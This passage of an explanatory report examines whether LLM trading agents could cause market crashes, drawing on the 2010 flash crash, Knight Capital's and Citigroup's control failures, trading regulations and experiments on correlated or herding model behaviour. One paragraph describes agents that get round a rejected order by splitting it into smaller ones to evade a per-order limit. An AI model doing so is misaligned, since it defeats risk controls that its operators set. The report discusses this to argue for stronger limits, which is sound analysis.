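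Agents as slow as TradingAgents, the multi-role design described earlier, could not repeat the frantic trading at 2:45. In its fastest setup, TradingAgents took over four minutes to reach a decision, and the steepest part of the 2010 fall lasted about three and a half. An agent that started thinking at 2:42 would have placed its order at about 2:46, when the price was already recovering. Its owner might lose by selling near the bottom, but by then the market was absorbing thousands of contracts a minute from the fund. Agents that make a single call to a model would be fast enough to join the fall.

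LLM agents could do harm even though they are slow, because the firms on the other side of their trades are fast. The fund's 2010 sale began thirteen minutes before the halt, and the order book collapsed only near the end of that period. A few thousand agents that all decide to sell over several minutes could take the fund's place, with high-frequency traders and market makers behaving as they did then.

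AI agents would need a lot more money to cause a crash like this in a big market. By 2:45 the fund had sold about $1.9 billion of futures. Robinhood's agent accounts hold about $250 million, so even if every agent sold everything, the total would be about an eighth of that. But it would be more than four times the roughly $57 million that buyers were still offering at the worst moment. Agents on today's scale couldn't have emptied the E-mini order book, but they could conceivably push prices down further when the book is almost empty. This comparison overstates the agents' potential effect, since their money is mostly in shares and options, and only part of any selling would reach futures.

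The shared news feed has the least precedent. In 2010 one company's decision produced the selling, and in 2016 the news story was probably a minor factor. The nearest example is from 2013, when a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, briefly pushed down share prices. Agents that read the same story could sell at the same time, so thousands of small accounts could affect the market much like one large seller.

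A fall of this kind might also last longer. Buyers came back quickly in 2010 partly because they could see no reason for the drop. If agents are selling because of a story, buyers may wait until they have worked out whether it is true. The longer the fall lasted, the closer lenders would come to demanding cash.

Agents might instead be the buyers. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up offers to slower traders who trade on the asset's value. LLM agents could fall into either group, depending on which model most people choose.

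## What did the Knight Capital failure show about controls inside trading firms?

The trading programs in those three crashes mostly worked as their owners intended. On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US brokerage and trading firm, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes and built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. No AI was involved, but the failure is still the best guide to what one faulty agent could do, because *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case, traces it step by step. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

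### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight added new code to SMARS so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on August 1.

The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new function, Knight's programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

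Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server still had Power Peg, which would therefore send child orders without end if anything called it.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when pre-market orders ran into the error. By 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the words "Power Peg disabled." Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read when they arrived.

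After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused flagged orders to trigger Power Peg there too.

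The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have and would need to buy back. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% and Knight made over half of the trades.

Together the two positions were about three and a half times what the fund's algorithm had sold by the worst moment of the 2010 crash. The broad market held up better during Knight's failure, probably in part because Knight bought nearly as much as it sold, with net purchases of only about $350 million. An agent with the same fault and a reason to sell everything would have no purchases to offset its sales.

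### Limits that didn't stop anything

Knight had a position limit that could have caught the error. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account, the "33 Account," which had a $2 million cap on its total position. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the cap within the first second. But Knight had not connected the cap to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued.

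The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large position building at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from because the 33 Account collected leftover positions from several sources. Knight had a rule that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it didn't apply to orders that customers had sent before the open for the opening auction, which included these 212.

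One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses hit a limit, so the firm knew how to build the control it needed, but it hadn't put one on SMARS. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

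The SEC correctly noted that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the episode, but such a check catches only the mistakes it is designed to find. An automatic cap on the firm's position would have limited the losses from this mistake and any other, including ones nobody had anticipated.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup's London business had many of the controls that Knight lacked, but a mistaken order still got through. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), on May 2, 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket of shares came to $444 billion.

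The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software had substituted −1 for the price, and the field read −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A last window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

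| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders with missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Trader cancels what is left | 42 | $24.6 billion |
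| Buyers take the rest | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls stopped nearly all of the basket, but the $1.4 billion that got through was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block is a limit that a trader can't override. In London, Citigroup had a $2 billion hard block on each stock but none on the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had used a whole-basket block since 2013. London also had a $100 million soft limit on the whole basket, which a trader could override, but because the data feed was down, the warning showed only that the total was unavailable. Another check suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had loosened its trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic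 made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Human monitoring didn't work either. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. Its staff were busy calling other desks and checking the news to learn why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader found the mistake and cancelled the sale.

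The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) faulted Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. It also noted that supervisors and Citigroup's own risk staff had repeatedly pointed out weak trading controls over the previous four years.

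Several brokers now offer AI agents that wait for a customer to approve each trade. Citigroup's trader, though a professional, approved the sale twice because the number on the screen looked familiar and the warnings were easy to dismiss. A customer who has approved 50 sensible trades from an agent is unlikely to check the next one more closely.

### What the rules require

Knight broke SEC Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange and began to apply a year before the failure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls that reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the broker itself, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's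 compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but their review never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first case under the rule.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that the rule covers all orders, whether a trader enters them or a computer generates them. The rule therefore covers an AI agent's share orders, but it doesn't cover futures, so it wouldn't have applied to the sale that began the 2010 crash. Each broker chooses its own limits, as long as it can justify them. The rule's text doesn't mention a kill switch, though the SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it misbehaved.

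The EU's rules are more detailed. RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, limit their orders, monitor trading as it happens and be able to shut a program off. In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance on how to apply it. Under the guidance, a firm should have hard blocks on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages a program sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself. When a program splits up a large order, the firm should also add up the pieces and compare the total with the original. This check, which ESMA says is meant to catch loops, would have stopped Power Peg.

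The guidance isn't binding, and RTS 6, which predates the spread of AI in trading, doesn't mention it. ESMA still asks firms to take AI into account when they set their limits, and expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's analysis, points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. It adds that the EU's AI Act does not classify trading as a high-risk use and so regulates it fairly lightly.

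ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines any part of an order, such as its timing or size, even if a person approves the order. The rules on algorithmic trading therefore still apply to a firm that requires human approval of an LLM agent's orders.

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU and has further rules in the FCA's handbook. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of firms that trade with their own money. The review made no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. CMS reports that most of the firms understood their duties but that compliance varied widely. The FCA's *CP26/30* (2026), a consultation that closed in October, could change related rules. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* lists proposals that would move the standard for trading venues into the FCA's handbook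 and scrap the one on market-making agreements. Neither standard sets limits inside trading firms.

### A Knight-type fault in an AI agent

Suppose a firm tells an LLM agent to buy 10,000 shares of a company through a software tool. The tool sends the order and the exchange fills it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent checks, finds no shares, reasonably concludes that the order failed, and sends it again. Like Power Peg, it would keep buying because it has no record that the order was filled.

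The rules handle this fault well. A check for duplicates should catch the second or third order, and if it doesn't, the capital limit will stop the buying at a loss the firm has decided it can bear. Neither check depends on why the agent sent the order, so a learned model poses no special problem. The agent's slowness also helps. At five seconds per order, it would send 540 orders in 45 minutes, while Knight's software completed about 4 million trades in that time.

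LLM agents tend to look for ways around obstacles. If the system rejects a fixed program's order for 10,000 shares as too large, the program will stop or send the same order again. An agent trying to finish its job might send ten orders for 1,000. ESMA warns firms not to let traders split a blocked order to get around a limit, and an agent could do the same without intending to break a rule. Limits on total positions are therefore much safer than limits on single orders, and the agent must not be able to change either kind.

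Published agent designs mostly leave such limits out. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven, and none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) outside the language model. The code for one design, QuantAgent, lacked the risk-management agent that its documentation describes. A second LLM that reviews the first one's trades is a weaker control than a fixed limit, because the same misleading headline can sway both.

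That finding concerns research code, and none of the seven releases could place a real order by itself. Anyone who connects one to a market has to go through a broker, whose limits apply. The gap would matter more at a trading firm that is its own broker, as Knight was. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model kept the agents from causing or deepening a crash.

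The money in an ordinary brokerage account limits the damage an agent can do. A looping agent could waste its owner's $1,700 but could hardly move a share price. The risk is greater if the same fault reaches many accounts at once. At Knight, the fault spread from one server to eight only because of a mistaken repair. A faulty update to a popular model could reach thousands of accounts in a day without any broker installing anything.

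### What counts as a tested version?

RTS 6 requires a firm to test a program before using it and again after any "material change." ESMA defines this as any modification that may alter the program's behavior or its risks, such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier or data feed. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Knight's untested change to the counting function remained in its software for seven years without causing harm.

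An LLM agent changes much more often than that. The model's developer may update it, the user can rewrite its instructions in a sentence, and an agent with a memory changes slightly after every trade. Any of these may alter how it trades, and switching models certainly can, as Wang and Saxena found when they compared three. Taken literally, the definition would require a firm to retest the agent almost continuously. If firms ignored all such changes, their test results would soon no longer apply to the agent in use.

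A trading firm can make testing workable by fixing the model version, treating the model, instructions and tools as a single unit, and retesting whenever any part changes. Memory is harder to handle because it is supposed to change, but the firm can wipe it regularly or test the agent with many different memories. These measures don't help with a retail broker's customer, who can quickly change an agent's whole strategy.

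Testing is also less conclusive for LLM agents because they can respond differently to the same situation. If an agent makes a serious error in one decision out of a thousand, a firm that runs 300 test decisions has a 74% chance of seeing no error, and it would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching one. If 150,000 accounts each used that agent for one decision a day, it would make about 150 serious errors daily. These errors would mostly be scattered across different stocks, and many would cancel out. An unusual situation that leads every copy of the agent to the same wrong answer is more dangerous, and repeating an ordinary test thousands of times won't reveal it.

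Even going back to the previous version may not be safe. Knight's technicians removed the new code from seven servers, returning them to software that had run for years without trouble only because no flagged orders were coming in. Similarly, a firm that returned to last month's model but kept this month's instructions and tools would be running an untested combination.

### Could firms switch an agent off?

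The figure most often quoted on this point comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software and services to banks. Its survey of 230 US banking professionals found that 72% thought their institution was least prepared for "reporting or shutting down an AI incident." American Banker reported this under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, and Wang and Saxena repeated it as a finding that 72% of US banks lack one control or the other.

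The survey asked bankers in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill switches, which add up to the 72% figure. A bank with a mediocre kill switch would be in the 34% if it did everything else well, and a bank with no kill switch would be left out if it had even worse problems elsewhere. The respondents were also thinking about AI in banking generally, and their biggest worries about AI agents were lending and debt collection. The survey suggests that many bankers are uneasy about shutting down AI systems, but it gives no usable estimate for trading desks.

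Banks can't expect much help from their regulators yet. US model-risk guidance revised in April excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving," according to American Banker.

Having a kill switch is also not enough. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control." At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken sale. Knight's staff could see the position growing but kept the system connected while they looked for the cause, losing an average of $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Finding the cause could take far longer with an LLM agent, since there may be no faulty line of code. A firm would do better to decide in advance what size of loss or position triggers the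 switch, and to investigate afterwards.

A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm with the positions it has already built up. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of shares. Switching off trading programs can also hurt others in the market if the programs are market makers and a sudden price move triggers the switches at several firms at once.

### Orders that pass every check

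All of these controls apply to one firm or one customer at a time. SEC staff explain that under Rule 15c3-5 a broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for trading with its own money. The broker doesn't have to add up activity across its customers. RTS 6 requires adding up only the pieces of a single order.

Suppose 3,000 agents each hold $1,700 of shares in the same small company for a customer, and the company's shares normally trade $5 million a day. The agents all read the same worrying article and sell. Each order is 0.03% of a normal day's trading, and each customer owns the shares being sold, so nothing is wrong with any single order. Together the orders total $5.1 million, more than a full day's trading. If they were one order, it would be rejected by the hard block Citigroup added after its accident, which stops any order larger than 95% of a stock's average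 daily volume.

Price limits offer some protection because they depend on the market price rather than on the customer. A broker might refuse any order to sell at more than 5% below the latest price. But each sale sets a new latest price, and the next order may go 5% below that. Ten orders in a row, each trading at its limit, would lower the price by about 40%.

A broker could monitor how much its customers' agents are selling in total. Robinhood, for example, keeps its agent accounts separate, so it could presumably work out how much of a stock they are all selling at any moment. It is less clear how the broker should respond. Refusing the orders would trap customers in a falling stock they had every right to sell, while people selling by hand got out ahead of them. Releasing the orders gradually would be gentler, but customers at the back of the line would still get worse prices. A trading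 pause at the exchange would at least treat every seller alike.

The broker would also count only its own customers. If the 3,000 agents were spread evenly over five brokers, each broker would see 600 of them selling a total of about $1 million of stock, a fifth of a normal day's trading, and might well decide this was nothing to worry about.

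## Do AI agents trade alike?

The 3,000 agents in that example do damage only because they all read the same article and decide to sell. Agents running the same model would probably react the same way much of the time. It is less clear that agents running rival companies' models would, and many customers can choose between models. The experimental evidence so far seems mixed. LLMs make similar mistakes, and the better ones resemble each other more, but LLMs copy other traders less than people do.

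### Why a thousand agents can count as two

Unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out, because one agent sells too much while another buys too much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calculates what remains when the mistakes are related. It splits each agent's order into two parts. One responds to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, as when an agent buys a share worth $120 that trades at $100. The other is whatever the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or the tone of the news. This second part isn't always a blunder, but it can fairly be called "error" because it doesn't reliably move the price toward the true value.

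Suppose N agents have errors with variance σ² (the average squared size of an error), and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. As more agents join, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second stays the same because it doesn't contain N.

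In this example, each agent's order is typically off by 10 shares in either direction, so σ² is 100. The table compares unrelated errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5.

| Agents | Variance of average error, ρ = 0 | Variance of average error, ρ = 0.5 | Typical combined error, ρ = 0 | Typical combined error, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 shares | 10 shares |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 32 shares | 74 shares |
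| 1,000 | 0.1 | 50.05 | 316 shares | 7,075 shares |

If a thousand agents each make an error with a standard deviation of 10 shares, their combined error has a standard deviation of 316 shares when the errors are independent and 7,075 shares when their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the average of the thousand agents is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. The price responds to the combined error. In calm conditions in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 316 shares would move the $100 price by 13 cents, and 7,075 shares would move it by $2.83.

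### How alike are different models?

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 invented trading situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Each model answered five times per situation. The researchers averaged the five answers, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

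Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. The researchers measured general capability with an exam-style test and a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers, neither of which tests trading. Whether the same company made both models had no detectable effect on the correlation. Even for a very large group of models, the variance of the average error could not fall below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of just under 0.5, close to the one in the table.

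If this is right, a market whose agents are split evenly between two companies' best models is not much safer than a market where they all run the same one. But seven models are limited evidence for that conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. One weak model that answered erratically would lower the correlation in all six of its pairs and could make general ability look more important than it is.

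Averaging five answers also hides some of the randomness in a single agent's decisions. A real agent acts on one answer, so these figures overstate how closely any two agents would resemble each other. This does little to reduce the risk from a large group of agents, because the randomness cancels out across the group and the shared part of their decisions remains.

Models also share mistakes in tests outside trading. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 LLMs, which agreed on the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

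The closest evidence to real trading comes from daily recommendations. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) examines buy and sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek's model on up to 24 large US stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models.

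Those figures exaggerate the agreement. When three models all recommend buying, they are right or wrong together, so the 0.96 mostly reflects the 97%. Zhang also excluded recommendations to hold, so a stock dropped out of the comparison whenever a model made one. That must have happened often, since Claude made 1,109 calls and Gemini only 685. More than a quarter of the calls from DeepSeek's model were to sell. The data also come from one person's system, which placed no orders large enough to move a price.

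Similar trading could also steady a market. If agents all kept buying after a price fall, they would cushion it until their cash ran out.

### Does a mix of models help?

Mixing models does seem to reduce one-sided trading when the models are small. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets with 15 agents that had different goals and amounts of starting money. When a company announced that it would issue new shares, markets made up entirely of Mistral agents produced only buy orders, and markets made up entirely of Qwen agents produced only sell orders. With five agents each from Mistral, Qwen and Llama, the orders were all on one side in only 4 of 30 runs. These models are weak by current standards, so the result is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that weak models are the least correlated.

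However, the mix of models that trade can differ a lot from the mix that people have installed. In another test, researchers changed only how a company's announcement of layoffs presented the news. Mistral agents traded at 14% of their opportunities when the announcement gave the bare facts and at 75% when it explained the layoffs, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across the 30 runs, the group went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders. The mix of installed models was balanced in both cases, so a regulator who counted models would have missed the change.

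In a larger follow-up with six new events, adding one favorable and one unfavorable comment to the same facts cut buy orders by more than half. Companies and news outlets choose the wording of a story, and every agent that reads it gets the same version.

AI agents may trade alike even though a trade that everyone else is making is usually a bad one. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with a game in which 11 agents repeatedly choose side A or side B and the smaller side wins. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents because they tended to choose the same side.

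The researchers then gave each agent a private random number that it could use to choose differently from the others. The agents rarely followed the number, and the advantage didn't return. Chong and colleagues also cite an experiment that rewarded pairs for choosing differently, in which pairs of identical LLMs matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

The pilot was small and noisy. A trading firm would presumably change an agent that kept losing money by following the crowd, but a retail customer with a small account might not notice for months.

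### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Similar trades are useful when they are correct. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's value jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. LLM agents, which saw a fairly accurate estimate of the value, traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the value as LLM agents replaced more of the random traders. With only LLM agents left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, which has the lowest general ability of the three, did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

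Then the researchers gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. Suppose the value has just jumped to 120 while the price is still around 100. An agent that trusts the estimate buys, while one that trusts the commentary calculates a value of 92 to 96 and sells. Because all the agents read the same commentary, adding more of them pushed the price further from the value. With only LLM agents trading, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was a harmless mixture.

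This was a severe test because the commentary was unanimous, wrong throughout, and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. No one in the simulated market knew better, whereas in a real market an investor who had done the research could buy the underpriced shares and push the price back up. There were only three runs of each condition, and each run used a single LLM, so the simulation can't show whether a mix of LLMs would have resisted the commentary. It also measures how far prices stray from value, not whether the market crashes, which other simulations test directly. The safest conclusion is that the benefit of LLM traders depends on the quality of the information they share.

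### Do agents follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested for a different kind of similarity, herding. Their 2025 paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The trader says in advance what they would do with a good hint and with a bad one. A trader who would buy either way is ignoring the hint, and is herding if most earlier traders also bought.

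The new study replaced the professionals with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the first of its two main versions, everyone knows that news has changed the asset's value, and following the hint is always the best choice. In the second, the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news, so the price moves too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable.

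| Share of decisions | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: followed the hint | 46% | 61% |
| Version 1: same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| Version 2: followed the hint | 51% | 97% |
| Version 2: same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

The LLMs never herded in either version. The 9% who ignored their hints in the first version all traded against the crowd.

The models acted independently largely because they reasoned poorly, mostly ignoring what other people's trades revealed. In one case, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 estimated from a bad hint that the asset was worth 30, so it decided to sell. With the earlier purchases also counted as evidence, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad hint, so the model should have followed the crowd and bought.

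Hansen and Lee changed the instructions to tell the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Just asking a model to act as a professional trader who maximizes profits for a firm made little difference. The models therefore need fairly specific guidance before they herd, but a trading firm has good reason to try to provide it.

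In a newer draft, Hansen and Lee (2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading using the behavior they had observed. With ordinary LLM traders, the price moved quickly to the asset's true value. With traders that had learned when to herd, the price typically got there even faster, but in a few runs almost everyone ended up on the wrong side. In the worst run, the price finished nearly 100 away from the true value, the largest error possible.

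### Copying others and reacting alike

Hansen and Lee's Fed study and the work of Ross and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding only if the trader sets aside private information to copy others. They explicitly exclude the risk that many firms will rely on similar models. Ross and colleagues measured how similarly models react to the same information, whether or not the models can see each other's trades.

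The difference comes from the hints. In the Fed experiment, each trader gets a separate hint. If 1,000 agents all follow their own hints, about 700 will be right and 300 wrong, and the market will move in the right direction. If all 1,000 instead follow a single hint, such as a widely read news story, there is a 30% chance that every one of them is wrong, even though none has copied another.

The discipline that made the LLMs look safe in the Fed experiment would also make them more likely to trade alike on a bad hint. In the second version of the experiment, three of the four models followed their hints every time. People given the same bad hint would have split, since only about half of the professionals' decisions simply followed the hint. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that if traders use AI to interpret the news, their "hints" may become more alike, and markets would then move together more.

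One of their side experiments shows how a single model's quirk could spread. The hints were originally white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers changed them to red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded in the wrong direction every time, even though the instructions explained the colors. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If thousands of customers had been using Claude 3.5, they would all have made the same mistake at once, and an update would have fixed it for all of them.

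LLMs do copy in some settings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, mentions a test in which models repeated analysts' ratings that researchers had put in their prompts. A "sell" rating takes less interpretation than a list of past trades because it is already a recommendation. Agents that read financial news will see many such ratings.

### Do LLM traders make smaller bubbles?

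A bubble forms when buyers push a price far above an asset's value, often because they hope to resell for more, and smaller bubbles would mean smaller crashes. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic bubble experiment in which the asset pays an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earns 5% interest, so a share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14. In 19 markets with human traders, the gap between the average price and that value was typically about 21. In markets with 20 copies of one LLM, the gap was typically about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the largest of the six models.

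When the researchers put all six models in the same market, the price stayed close to 14 in two of three runs. In the third, a bubble formed, but it was smaller than the bubbles human traders usually produce.

This experiment makes LLMs look better at pricing assets than they are, because a trader can calculate the correct price with one division. Hansen and Lee point out that the instructions contain all the information needed. Nobody can calculate the value of a young AI supplier this way.

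The LLM traders were also more uniform than the human ones. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) likewise found less variety among GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents than among people in a price-forecasting experiment. Prices can stay calm when traders behave alike, but only as long as their shared strategy happens to be a good one.

Newer experiments with more models are less reassuring. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 LLMs in a market where six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60. Higher forecasts push the price up. Some of the most advanced models kept the price at 60, but others produced bubbles much like those in the human version of the experiment. When the researchers mixed models in a market, the same set-up could lead to a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in the next.

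The mixed markets also complicate the Fed result. When advanced models shared a market with agents that expected price rises to continue, they began to forecast the same thing. This earned them more in that market, because accurate forecasts were profitable and forecasting a higher price helped to raise it. The extra profit sometimes came with larger price swings. So although LLMs ignored a list of other people's trades in the Fed experiment, they may still follow other traders when the price reflects what those traders are doing.

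Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a bubble experiment like Henning's with 14 LLMs. Their agents expected recent price changes to continue and acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors do. People often expect a share to fall but don't get around to selling it, which slows a crash a little. Instructions designed to counter particular biases made bubbles smaller, and instructions designed to encourage those biases made bubbles bigger.

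Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use such instructions as guardrails. That might work for a trading firm, but a retail customer can write "buy whatever is going up" in a few seconds, and a popular set of instructions could spread to thousands of accounts.

### What the experiments leave out

The controlled experiments used models older than today's best. Those in the Fed study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the most capable one that Ross and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the trend they found continues, today's strongest models resemble each other even more, but seven models are too few to extend the trend very far. A new version can also remove a flaw that every copy of the old one shared, as happened between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7.

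In some ways, laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how similarly AI agents trade. The agents usually get the same instructions, decide at the same time and start with similar amounts of money. Ross and colleagues say that identical starting portfolios were the main source of shared behavior across models in their simulated market, because the agents ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real customers hold different assets and give their agents different goals, and an agent that checks the news at 9 a.m. will trade hours before one that checks it at 3 p.m.

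But the experiments also leave out things that could make real agents trade more alike, such as a broker's default model or instructions that thousands of people copy from the same website. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that measures herding in the live trades of AI agents. For decades, economists have had a standard measure of herding, which tests whether the numbers of traders buying and selling a given stock over some period differ by more than chance would explain. A broker could apply it to its agent accounts without much trouble, and for agents built into its own app, it could also compare customers who chose different models. A few weeks of records that included a bad day for the market would be better evidence of how real agents trade than another simulation.

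## Can AI agents crash a simulated market?

Agents that sell in response to the same news will crash a market only if they sell faster than other investors are willing to buy. In May, Xia and colleagues pointed out that research was missing on how large numbers of agents affect markets, and called for simulations before such agents are used. In September, Wang and Saxena published such a simulation. They measured how three LLMs trade after a price fall or a piece of news, then let hundreds of agents that decide the same way trade in a simulated market, where a single fake headline caused a crash.

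### Three models with 300 shares each

The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash, all fairly light. Each model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. The prompt listed recent prices, the position's profit or loss and a cap of 600 shares, and the model had to respond with one order to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, and made the position either new or already down 3%. In half of the 108 situations, they added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting. They ran each model three times on each situation.

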